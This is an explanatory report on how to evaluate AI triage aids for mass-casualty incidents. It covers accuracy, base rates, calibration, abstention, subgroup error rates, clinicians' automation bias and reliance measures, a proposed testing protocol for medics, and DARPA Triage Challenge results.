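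The table adds a series of START exercises from *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* and three studies of real patients. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* reviews the START study of 100 patients. The SALT figures, from *Development and validation of SALT Triage method*, are for one nurse with no previous SALT training. The last row is the California train crash.

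| Test | Casualties assessed | Correct | Overtriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, combined studies | Varied | 73% | 14% | 10% |
| Ten Second Triage, exercise | 259 | 80% | 13% | 6% |
| START, exercises | 1,090 | 84% | 13% | 4% |
| START, patients | 100 | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| SALT, patients | 100 | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| START, train crash | 148 | 45% | 53% | 2% |

People did clearly worse with real patients. The drop was steepest for the most urgent patients. Triage with START identified only 13.8% of the red patients among the 100, and the nurse using SALT identified 23%. One likely reason is that organisers write exercise casualties to fit a category, while real injuries fit the categories less neatly. The three studies are small and used different methods to decide the right category, so they don't establish a reliable figure for real incidents, but they suggest that 73% overestimates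 human performance.

The responders' background may also matter. Park and colleagues describe health staff and others as performing similarly, but in the runs with a single service, ambulance teams sorted 65 of 74 casualties correctly (88%), while police and fire teams sorted 82 of 111 (74%). There were only five such runs, and with 37 casualties in each, results vary a good deal by chance from run to run. Even so, a seller could make an aid look better by comparing it with the less experienced group.

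The percentages in the table are shares of all casualties, so they aren't comparable with the 5% target, which is a share of the seriously injured. In the train crash, paramedics undertriaged three of 148 patients, or 2%. But only the 28 red and yellow patients could have been undertriaged, and the rate among them was 11%. Among the two red patients, it was zero.

ATRACT's 85.7% is not comparable with any of these figures, because naming one of six scripted actions is a different task from choosing a triage colour. A fair test would give the same medics the same drone footage, with the aid for some casualties and without it for others. Medics at a cordon can't touch casualties, so triage from raw video would probably be less accurate than triage on foot. The aid is worth using before medics go in only if it improves on their accuracy from raw video.

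### How common severe injury is

The same aid can produce mostly false alarms at one incident and mostly correct ones at another. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* reports that about 10% of ordinary trauma victims have an Injury Severity Score of at least 16, a common hospital threshold for serious injury. Among victims of terrorist blasts, the share is close to 29%. Suppose an aid flags 90% of severe casualties and wrongly flags 20% of the others. For every 1,000 casualties, it would give these results:

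| | 10% severe | 29% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and flagged | 90 | 261 |
| Severe but missed | 10 | 29 |
| Not severe but flagged | 180 | 142 |
| Not severe, not flagged | 720 | 568 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 65% |
| Share of unflagged people who are severe | 1.4% | 4.9% |

After a bus crash with many minor injuries, two flags in three would be false, and medics might start to ignore them. If the same software were used after a bombing, most flags would be right, but an unflagged person would be more than three times as likely to be severely injured as an unflagged person after the crash.

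Newgard and colleagues changed their method for this reason. The 2011 guideline admitted a new triage criterion if at least 20% of the patients who met it were seriously injured, a share that depends on how common serious injury is. The newer guideline uses the positive likelihood ratio, which does not:

likelihood ratio = share of severe casualties flagged ÷ share of other casualties flagged

For the aid in the table, this is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the odds of severe injury by 4.5 gives the odds after a flag. If 10% of cases are severe, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 4.5 to 9 after it, or one chance in three.

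The table's last row also shows how the choice of definition can make undertriage look small. Trauma centres often use the Cribari matrix, which counts undertriage as the share of severe cases among people *not* flagged. By that definition, this aid would meet the 5% target at both incidents, although it misses one severe casualty in ten. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* reports the criticism that the matrix underestimates undertriage where minor injuries are common, and instead uses the share of severe cases missed. A buyer should insist on the share missed too.

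### When 90% should mean 90%

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Of 100 suggestions marked "90%", about 90 should be correct. Testers check this by grouping suggestions with similar confidence, as in this invented test of 200:

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| 70% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
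| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The gaps are 12, 5 and 5 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of suggestions, is 8.5 points, which engineers call the expected calibration error. The first row is more useful here than the average, because it shows that the aid is overconfident where a busy medic is most likely to accept its advice. Testers should also check each triage category separately, since an aid may be too cautious about red and overconfident about green.

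Good calibration alone doesn't make an aid useful. An aid that gave every casualty a 29% chance of severe injury would be perfectly calibrated for terrorist blasts, but it would not help anyone decide whom to treat first.

Calibration can also fail when severe injury is more or less common than it was in the training data. Suppose half the casualties in training were severe, and the aid correctly gave some of them an 80% chance of severe injury, which is odds of 4 to 1. At an incident where only 10% of casualties are severe, those odds should be nine times lower, which makes the chance about 31%. This correction assumes that severe and minor injuries look the same as they did in training. ATRACT's developers scripted six behaviours, four of them injured, so the mix of injuries in their footage cannot be used to estimate how common injury will be in the field.

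### When the aid gives no answer

Abstention means the aid gives no answer when its confidence is too low. It can prevent bad advice, but it also lets a developer raise accuracy by leaving out the hard cases. Accuracy therefore needs to be reported with coverage, the share of cases in which the aid gave an answer.

Rusiecki and colleagues report that their network raised triage accuracy from 14% to 53%, but these figures count blank answers as wrong. Among the answers the system gave, accuracy rose only from 45% to 56%, so most of the improvement came from answering more often. The competition's scoring encouraged answering more often, because a wrong answer about bleeding scored zero rather than losing points.

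*Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues at Google, 2025), a much larger study, tested a system that reads heart rate from a phone's front camera. The system discards low-confidence readings, and in everyday use it produced a valid reading from 43% of videos.

| Skin tone group | Videos with a valid reading | Average error in valid readings |
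|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 58% | 5.0% |
| Medium | 45% | 5.1% |
| Darkest | 25% | 7.8% |

Liao and colleagues call the measurements equitable because the error stayed below 10% in every group and the differences between groups were within a margin they had set in advance. That term fits the readings the system kept, but it is less convincing for the whole system, which gave people with the darkest skin a reading less than half as often as people with the lightest. A lost reading hardly matters for a phone that takes hundreds of videos a day, but a drone may get only one good view of a casualty.

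Missing readings may also be more common among patients in more serious condition. In the laboratory, the phone system produced a reading in 78% of videos of people at rest but in 62% of videos taken after exercise. People who have just exercised have fast heart rates, as do many people who are losing blood.

The aid's safety therefore depends partly on what it does when it cannot get a reading. If it substitutes an average heart rate, as one part of the Pennsylvania system tended to do, it will undertriage some of the people it could not measure, and many of them may have dark skin. The aid should mark these casualties as not assessed and keep them in the queue for a responder. Testers should then count how many of the unassessed casualties were severe.

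### Errors that fall on the same people

An aid can meet the target on average even when most of its errors fall on one group. Suppose a test includes 200 severe casualties, 180 filmed by day and 20 at night, and the aid misses four by day and six at night. Overall undertriage is 5%, which meets the target, but the rate is 2% by day and 30% at night. With only 20 night cases, the true night rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, but even 15% is three times the target. If the explosion in the market happens after dark, the night rate applies to every severe casualty.

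Even at the step of finding people, error rates differ between groups. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars, cites earlier findings that detectors miss children more often than adults and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. Its own tests compare miss rates by leg and elbow position, the direction the body faces and which joints are hidden. They also compare people of similar height in the picture, because detectors may miss a child just for being small. Most pedestrians are upright, so a triage aid needs separate results for people who are lying down, curled up or partly under rubble.

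Lighting can change the size, or even the direction, of a detection gap between skin tones. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), detectors found people with lighter skin more easily in well-lit scenes, but the difference in dim scenes was not significant. In another analysis with filtered skin-tone labels, the model did better on darker skin by most measures but gave higher confidence scores to correct detections of people with lighter skin. Averaging each skin tone's results over all conditions would hide these differences.

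Developers can't add this information later. *SAMA* (2026), a study of camera-based heart rate measurement, tried to estimate skin tone from the recordings themselves. The estimates depended mainly on exposure and white balance, and light-skinned people filmed in dim light were estimated to have dark skin. *SAMA* concludes that skin tone has to be measured during recording, with a colour reference and a colorimeter. Its five datasets contained almost no dark-skinned people, so it does not claim that the method works equally well for everyone.

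A test with few people from a group could easily miss a real and harmful difference in errors, so finding no difference is weak reassurance. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026) found no significant interaction between body size and skin tone in the errors of wearable heart-rate sensors, but it advises caution because few participants had the darker skin type 5.

Clothing and smoke need the same treatment. Dark clothing can hide blood from a colour camera, and Team Chiron found that smoke can look like blood. Developers cannot test every combination of conditions. Even with only two levels each, skin tone, clothing, age, posture, night and smoke make 64 combinations, and testing 59 severe casualties in each would require 3,776. Developers have to test the combinations most likely to cause errors, such as dark skin in low light or bleeding seen through smoke, and exclude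 the rest from the operating conditions until they have evidence.

### The error report a buyer should demand

A buyer should ask for the pass marks before the results. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* is a useful model from remote care, where the software also works without a physical examination. The study found no agreed limits for this kind of system, so it set its own before the analysis: under 5% undertriage for urgent cases, under 15% for non-urgent cases, and under 30% overtriage. It explained the basis for each limit. A drone aid also needs separate undertriage limits for urgent and non-urgent cases, and all its limits should reflect how many medics and ambulances are likely to be available.

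The next table compares what the report should contain with the main text of ATRACT's paper. Ahmad and colleagues describe their system as still limited for battlefield use and plan to collect more data, so the paper's gaps are normal for a prototype, though they would not be acceptable in a product sold to ambulance services.

| What the report should give | What ATRACT's paper gives |
|---|---|
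| Raw numbers of casualties, severe cases and different people filmed | Percentages, probably from seven clips |
| A confusion matrix for the categories that medics will see | A matrix for six acted behaviours, not for the three injury levels |
| Undertriage and overtriage, with definitions and 95% intervals | None |
| The total cost of errors under weights fixed in advance, with living people marked dead counted separately | None |
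| Calibration for each category, and the share of severe cases in the test | None |
| How often the aid gave no answer, and how many of those casualties were severe | None |
| Results by skin tone, clothing, age, posture, light and smoke | None; the participants were young, healthy cadets |
| Results for the same kind of responder with and without the aid, on the same footage | None |

If a seller will provide only one of these, the buyer should ask for a separate raw confusion matrix for each group and condition. An ambulance service can use those counts to calculate the intervals itself, apply its own weights to each type of error, and estimate how many false alarms to expect at the incidents it usually attends.

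## How responders attend to and rely on the aid

Tests of the software leave out the last step, in which a medic accepts or rejects each suggestion. The medic may overlook a casualty, misread a card, accept a bad suggestion or reject a good one. These errors can harm a casualty just as a wound missed by the camera can, and testers can measure how often each error happens.

Operators also affect the data the software receives. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI-assisted ultrasound system. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. A drone pilot who films every casualty from one side could affect a triage aid's accuracy just as much.

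### Following wrong advice

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. In the market, a medic might confirm an incorrect yellow for the man with a metal fragment in his back, or never look towards a collapsed stall because the map shows no icon there.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%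 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Automation bias may explain only part of the gap. The control group had good advice on all six cases and the other group on only three, so the rest may come from the second group having less help. A comparison with a group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

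In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared doctors with and without a voice-based assistant that offered diagnoses during the consultation, using cases chosen to be difficult. When the assistant was wrong, doctors using it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases. Doctors without it gave that diagnosis in 40.4%, because it was tempting even without the assistant's suggestion. The assistant therefore accounts for only about 16.5 of the 56.9 percentage points.

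*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that those with more experience relied less on the AI, and cautions that they may also fail to use accurate advice.

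Other doctors have handled poor advice well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors six hard treatment decisions, with advice from a system known to perform badly on such cases. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think the weak advice prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. However, this comparison does not show whether the doctors would have done better without advice.

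Whether a medic at a cordon would act like these doctors or like the radiologists probably depends on how easily the medic can check the aid's advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complex. A medic who sees a casualty only through the aid's cameras has few ways to check its advice.

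### The switch rate and the keep rate

Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, testers ask the medic for an answer, show the aid's suggestion and then ask for a final answer. Two kinds of case are informative:

switch rate = wrong first answers that the person drops for correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

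keep rate = right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the aid agree from the start, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the person judged the advice or happened to share its answer.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates in 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist classified 24 pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice that was wrong for five of the pictures.

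| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The switch rate was 10% (139 of 1,384) and the keep rate was 86% (487 of 569), so the dermatologists usually resisted wrong advice but rarely used correct advice to fix a mistake. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, although the advice was right 79% of the time and the researchers had told them roughly how accurate it was. The study counted hesitant answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a doctor who moved partway towards correct advice may not have counted as switching.

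Doctors who trusted the system more switched to its correct advice more often but kept their own right answers less often. Explanations can have the same mixed effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown similar past examples switched to correct advice more often than people shown which features mattered, but they kept their own right answers less often than people shown no explanation. Reporting only how often people switched would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

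A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed that measured appropriate reliance, 20 used novices. The evidence on reliance therefore comes mostly from people unlike medics, so studies of doctors are especially valuable.

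### How a more accurate aid can make a worse team

In an invented example, a medic judges 100 casualties from drone video and is right about 70 of them. The ambulance service can buy aid A, which is right about 80, or aid B, which is right about 86. Aid A makes most of its mistakes on casualties it has little data on, and its card shows what data is missing, so medics often catch the mistakes. Aid B presents its mistakes with the same high confidence as its correct answers. The example assumes that medics who are wrong switch to correct advice half the time with either aid, and that medics who are right keep their answer against wrong advice 80% of the time with aid A but only 25% of the time with aid B.

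| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Medic and aid both right | 60 | 58 |
| Medic wrong, aid right | 20 | 28 |
| Medic right, aid wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| Medic's errors corrected | 10 | 14 |
| Medic's right answers lost | 2 | 9 |
| Final answers right | 78 | 75 |

Compared with aid A, aid B corrects four more of the medic's errors but leads the medic to abandon seven more right answers, so the team does worse with aid B even though it is more accurate. To do as well as the team using aid A, medics using aid B would have to keep at least half of their right answers.

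Both teams do worse than their aid would alone, as the dermatologists did. When an aid has proven accurate on the same kind of case, this is a reason to question what the human check adds. It is a weak reason to remove the medic from remote triage, because no aid has yet been shown to reach 80% accuracy on real casualties, and smoke or darkness can create conditions that no test has covered.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, describe the problem mathematically. In their model, the user either accepts the advice or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case costs a further λ points in time and effort. If the user is right with probability a when working alone, a rational user accepts the advice whenever:

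AI's confidence ≥ a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

With a = 0.9, β = 4 and λ = 0.25, the medic should accept any suggestion with at least 85% confidence. If more casualties arrive and the medic's time becomes four times as valuable, λ rises to 1 and the threshold falls to 70%. Time pressure can therefore lead even a rational medic to accept suggestions with lower confidence.

The software's accuracy matters only when its confidence is above the threshold, since the user ignores its other recommendations. On one artificial dataset, a model that Bansal and colleagues trained for teamwork was less accurate on its own (69% instead of 86%) but raised the team's score from 0.593 to 0.654. On hospital records, the same approach improved the team's predicted score but lowered its actual score from 0.800 to 0.765. The work shows that the most accurate aid can lead to a lower team score than a less accurate one, but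 not that this is common. It also assumes that the software's stated confidence is accurate, which a buyer would have to check.

### Where people look when the advice is unsafe

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen showing AI advice. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, then saw the advice and could revise the doses. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made the recommended doses dangerously high or low for two of the patients.

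The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the study's abstract includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, but a medic at a cordon may have nobody to ask. The nurse then tried to argue the doctors out of their decisions about unsafe advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. These doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations beside it received 94 and 75 fixations respectively, a difference too uncertain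 to interpret with so few people. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

The doctors did not look back at the monitor, chart or patient any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have recognised an absurd dose from experience. Experience would help less in triage, where "yellow" is a plausible category for almost anyone and responders can find the error only by checking the evidence.

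The doctors also divided their attention unevenly. Nagendran and colleagues compared the doctors' gaze with what chance would produce, given how much of the view each object filled. The monitor received 12.5 times its expected share, the AI screen 6.5 times, the chart 1.6 times and the patient 1.3 times. The patient was a mannequin, which gives a doctor less to look at than a living person, so the last figure may be too low. Still, a medic watching a tablet at the cordon could easily miss a casualty coming out of a side door.

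A headset could further reduce a responder's awareness of the surroundings. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (European Defence Agency, 2025) describes a fictional armed-drone pilot whose head-mounted display may strongly reduce this awareness, and a teammate who watches the sky as well as the video. Although the scenario provides no measurements, the same division of work would suit two medics at a cordon.

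The 83% is probably higher than medics could achieve. The doctors had no time limit and took 5.4 minutes per patient on average, whereas a medic with forty casualties may have 15 seconds for each. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose extreme doses, which may have made unsafe advice easier to spot.

### What helps people to reject bad advice

Image explanations did not help clinicians recover from biased models' errors in a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with a heat map of the X-ray. Deliberately biased models lowered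 it by 11.3 points. One of these tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map marked irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

Written explanations have done no better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. They overrode wrong advice measurably less often when it was separated by type of data than when it was combined into one suggestion. A casualty card that lists findings sensor by sensor could have the same effect. Such a card also shows what the sensors missed, which might make a difference, but only a test with medics can show whether it does.

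A warning about the individual case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating supplied by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

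The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the lights and how much from the reminder about overall accuracy. The lights also depended on three models that did not share ChatGPT's planted errors. On a drone, several models would process the same smoky image and might all make the same mistake.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also help. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on face matching fell steeply when the AI's predictions were wrong, and it cites early evidence that deciding independently first reduces overreliance. Deciding first takes time, so a triage aid might require it only for casualties whose advice rests on poor evidence.

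### Correct alerts that people do not act on

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that monitored calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and generated an alert for the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. A computer randomly selected whether the dispatcher saw each alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the patient was in cardiac arrest.

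Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they were no faster with alerts. Yet across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. A buyer who saw only the second comparison would have expected the alerts to provide a clear benefit.

Without visible alerts, dispatchers missed 32 of 336 arrests. At that rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 in the alert group, but they missed 22. The alerts may therefore have led dispatchers to recognize about eight of the 30 arrests they would otherwise have missed, a switch rate of roughly 27%, although the true rate could be zero.

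The trial had little chance of showing success. Blomberg and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts could have improved by at most 9.5 points. The trial didn't find the large benefit they had hoped for, but there could still be a smaller one that would save lives.

Alarm fatigue may have contributed. People with alarm fatigue respond less often or more slowly to alarms because so many have been false. In the alert group, 82% of the alerts were for calls without a confirmed cardiac arrest. The trial did not test whether these false alerts led dispatchers to ignore the true ones, so this is a plausible guess. Acting on every alert in both groups would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. A city might accept that increase, but two medics facing forty casualties have no spare capacity for false alerts.

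### One medic and several robots

Suppose one medic supervises four ground robots, and each sends an assessment every minute. The medic has 15 seconds for each assessment and no time for anything else. If a robot gets stuck on rubble and needs 45 seconds of attention, three more assessments arrive in the meantime. The medic can catch up only by spending less time on each, and would then be more likely to accept wrong advice. With two robots, the medic would have 30 seconds for each assessment and some room for interruptions.

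The medic's workload also depends on more than the number of robots. In the European Defence Agency's scenario, a lost radio link adds to the operator's workload because she can't tell whether the cause is jamming, range or a fault. A medic who lost contact with a robot would have to work out whether its earlier findings were still valid and whether it would return. An aid that performs well with one robot and an attentive medic might therefore fail with four robots, even with the same software and medic.

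### What In the Moment measures

In October 2025, British and American researchers tested whether medics would hand over triage decisions to AI altogether. The trial was part of In the Moment, a DARPA programme on AI for hard choices with no agreed right answer, for which Kitware built its triage software. Langford reports in the UK Defence Journal that the trial used simulated mass casualty incidents at Merville Barracks in Colchester and RAF Brize Norton.

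The researchers assessed each participant's priorities, such as how they weighed saving the most lives against quality of life or a casualty's role. They then set up an AI "lead medic" to either match those priorities or differ from them. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Langford reported that the analysis was still under way.

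Hiding the AI's involvement kept participants' feelings about machines from affecting their answers. It also makes the result harder to apply, because medics in service would know what they were using. Research on how this knowledge affects people is unsettled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites some studies that found people tolerate errors less from machines and others that found people rely on machines more.

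A medic's willingness to delegate to an AI measures trust, which can be high even when the system does not deserve it. Suppose the medic and the AI would both treat the casualty with the best chance of survival first. The medic reads the AI's decisions, agrees with them and is willing to delegate. If the AI's sensors then miss severe bleeding in three casualties out of ten, it will apply the shared priority to false information, yet the medic would have been just as willing to delegate.

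A higher score for matching someone's priorities has the same limit. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tests language models on triage scenarios that often have no right answer. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion, and the model scores by choosing the one that matches its target level. The test doesn't require the model to find wounds, so even a perfect score doesn't measure that ability.

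Shared priorities still matter when a triage decision has no correct answer. The decision to class a dying patient as grey so that two others can have the ambulance is partly moral, and an AI that made it against the responsible medic's values would be unsuitable however good its sensors were. The trial could help assess whether an AI shares the medic's priorities, but researchers would have to assess the rest of its trustworthiness by checking its decisions against the casualties' actual injuries.

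### A protocol for testing responders before deployment

The following protocol combines the useful features of these experiments and avoids some of their gaps. Testers randomly assign sixty medics to three groups. Every medic watches the same recorded drone footage of a staged incident and judges forty casualties.

| Group | What the medics do | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Sort casualties from the raw footage | How well medics manage without suggestions |
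| Normal use | See the footage and the aid together, as in service | Whether the aid improves decisions, and at what cost in time |
| Answer first | Choose a category, then see the aid and choose again | The switch rate and the keep rate |

The third group can't replace the second, because deciding first may itself protect people from bad advice. The group without the aid shows which errors medics would have made anyway, as it did in the study by Cusacovich and colleagues.

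If the aid is right about 80% of the time, testers plant errors in eight of the forty suggestions. They copy mistakes the aid has made, such as a normal breathing rate from a failed radar reading, and leave some severe casualties without an icon on the map. The first few suggestions are correct, so that medics have a reason to rely on the aid. Testers tell the medics beforehand that the aid can be wrong, but not where, and explain everything afterwards.

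Twenty medics in the answer-first group would see 160 planted errors in total. If 70% of their first answers were right and every planted error came with a suggestion, 112 cases would count towards the keep rate. Because decisions by the same medic tend to be similar, those 112 cases would give about as much information as 58 independent ones, assuming a correlation of 0.2. A measured keep rate of 80% would then be accurate to within about 10 percentage points either way. Missing icons need to be counted separately because they give medics no advice to reject, so testers should add casualties to have enough cases.

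**Gaze and timing.** The software logs when each suggestion appears, when the medic opens the picture and when the medic decides. Eye-tracking glasses show whether the medic looked at the list of unseen body parts, and how long the medic went without looking up. Festor and colleagues got usable gaze data from only half of their doctors, so testers need spare participants and a trial of the glasses outdoors. Testers also record whether the medic acted on the list, for example by sending the drone to film a casualty's back, because a medic can look at the list without understanding it. During each run, an actor collapses beside the cordon, away from the screen, and testers time how long the medic takes to notice.

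**Fatigue and workload.** Each medic does two sessions in random order, one when rested and one at the end of a long shift, with different casualties in each. False alarms occur as often as they would in service. Testers repeat the sessions with the largest number of robots that one medic would supervise, then test again after some months of use. They shouldn't assume that practice will correct overreliance, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that doctors struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions.

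Before the first session, testers set pass marks for the smallest acceptable reduction in undertriage compared with the group without the aid, and for the largest acceptable increases in overtriage and decision time. They also set a minimum keep rate for severe casualties, because those decisions matter most and an average across all casualties could hide a low rate. Medics must meet each pass mark separately when rested, when tired and with each number of robots. If they meet the marks with two robots but not with four, the operating conditions must limit each medic to two.

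## What field competitions with medics have shown

The DARPA Triage Challenge tested complete systems, from sensor to medic, in staged disasters outside the laboratory. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the challenge in November 2023 and held one competition in each of the next three autumns. DARPA designed the scoring to pick winners, and a winning score leaves out much of what an ambulance service would need to know.

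### Rules that resemble the cordon

Actors and manikins with simulated injuries lie, sit or wander around a course that the competing team has not seen. Robots have up to about 30 minutes to find and assess them, and may not touch anyone or move rubble. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), written for the final, ground robots must stay at least two metres from a casualty, and drones must keep a minimum distance of one to ten metres, depending on their weight. The course has no internet connection, so teams must run their software on equipment they bring. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes a typical division of work, in which a drone surveys the scene while ground robots visit each casualty.

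The organisers add darkness, smoke, dust, fog, flashing lights and recorded explosions. They hide some casualties under shallow rubble and let others walk about. They exclude extreme temperatures, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials. They may also delay a run in high wind or heavy rain, so a good score doesn't show how a drone would perform in a storm.

In 2024, teams faced three courses, including a plane crash and a convoy ambush, according to the University of Maryland. The systems were still unreliable. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists 33 runs by eleven teams, and 13 of those runs scored zero. The list doesn't include reasons, so a zero could reflect a robot that failed to start or software that got everything wrong. Either fault would leave a medic at the cordon without help. Team Chiron, which tested its Bayesian network at this event, came fourth.

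### The 2025 scores: a plane crash and a night ambush

The second competition had two scored courses, one modelled on a C-130 transport plane crash and the other on a night ambush. DARPA published each team's score on both.

| Team | C-130 crash | Night ambush | Total | Change from crash to night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 | −64% |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 | −36% |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 | +4% |
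| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 | −50% |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 | +155% |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 | +3% |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 | +233% |
| Robotika | 36 | 0 | 36 | −100% |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

DART won comfortably overall because of its score on the plane crash course, but came fourth on the night course. The courses may have offered different numbers of points, so the size of any one team's drop means little. Fewer available points at night would not by itself explain the results, though, because four of the seven teams that scored on both courses did better at night. The systems evidently suited different conditions, or some had a bad run, and one run per course is too few to tell which. An ambulance service that expected to fly mostly after dark would have had little reason to choose DART.

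The scoring in 2025 also rewarded guessing. In 2024, a wrong answer about severe bleeding had cost nothing. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, the 2025 event gave four points for a correct answer and took away two for a wrong one. If p is the chance of being right, the expected gain from answering is:

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

The expected score for an answer is positive whenever its probability of being correct, p, is above one third. The only possible answers were "present" and "absent", so a coin toss would score one point on average, while a blank would score none. The penalty was also the same for missing a severe bleed as for reporting one that wasn't there, although missing one is far more dangerous.

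Medics first took part that year, in what DARPA (2025) calls a special event. The published rankings cover only the runs by machines alone.

### Four component tests in 2026

The final took place at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, from 5 to 13 November 2026. It began with four tests, called gates, that measured separate abilities. In all but the first, a team without suitable robots could carry its sensors around the course by hand.

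| Gate | What the system reports | Minimum for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find (15 minutes) | Where each casualty is | 60% of casualties found, with the robots steering themselves at least 60% of the time |
| 2. First triage (5 minutes) | One of five categories | 60% of categories right |
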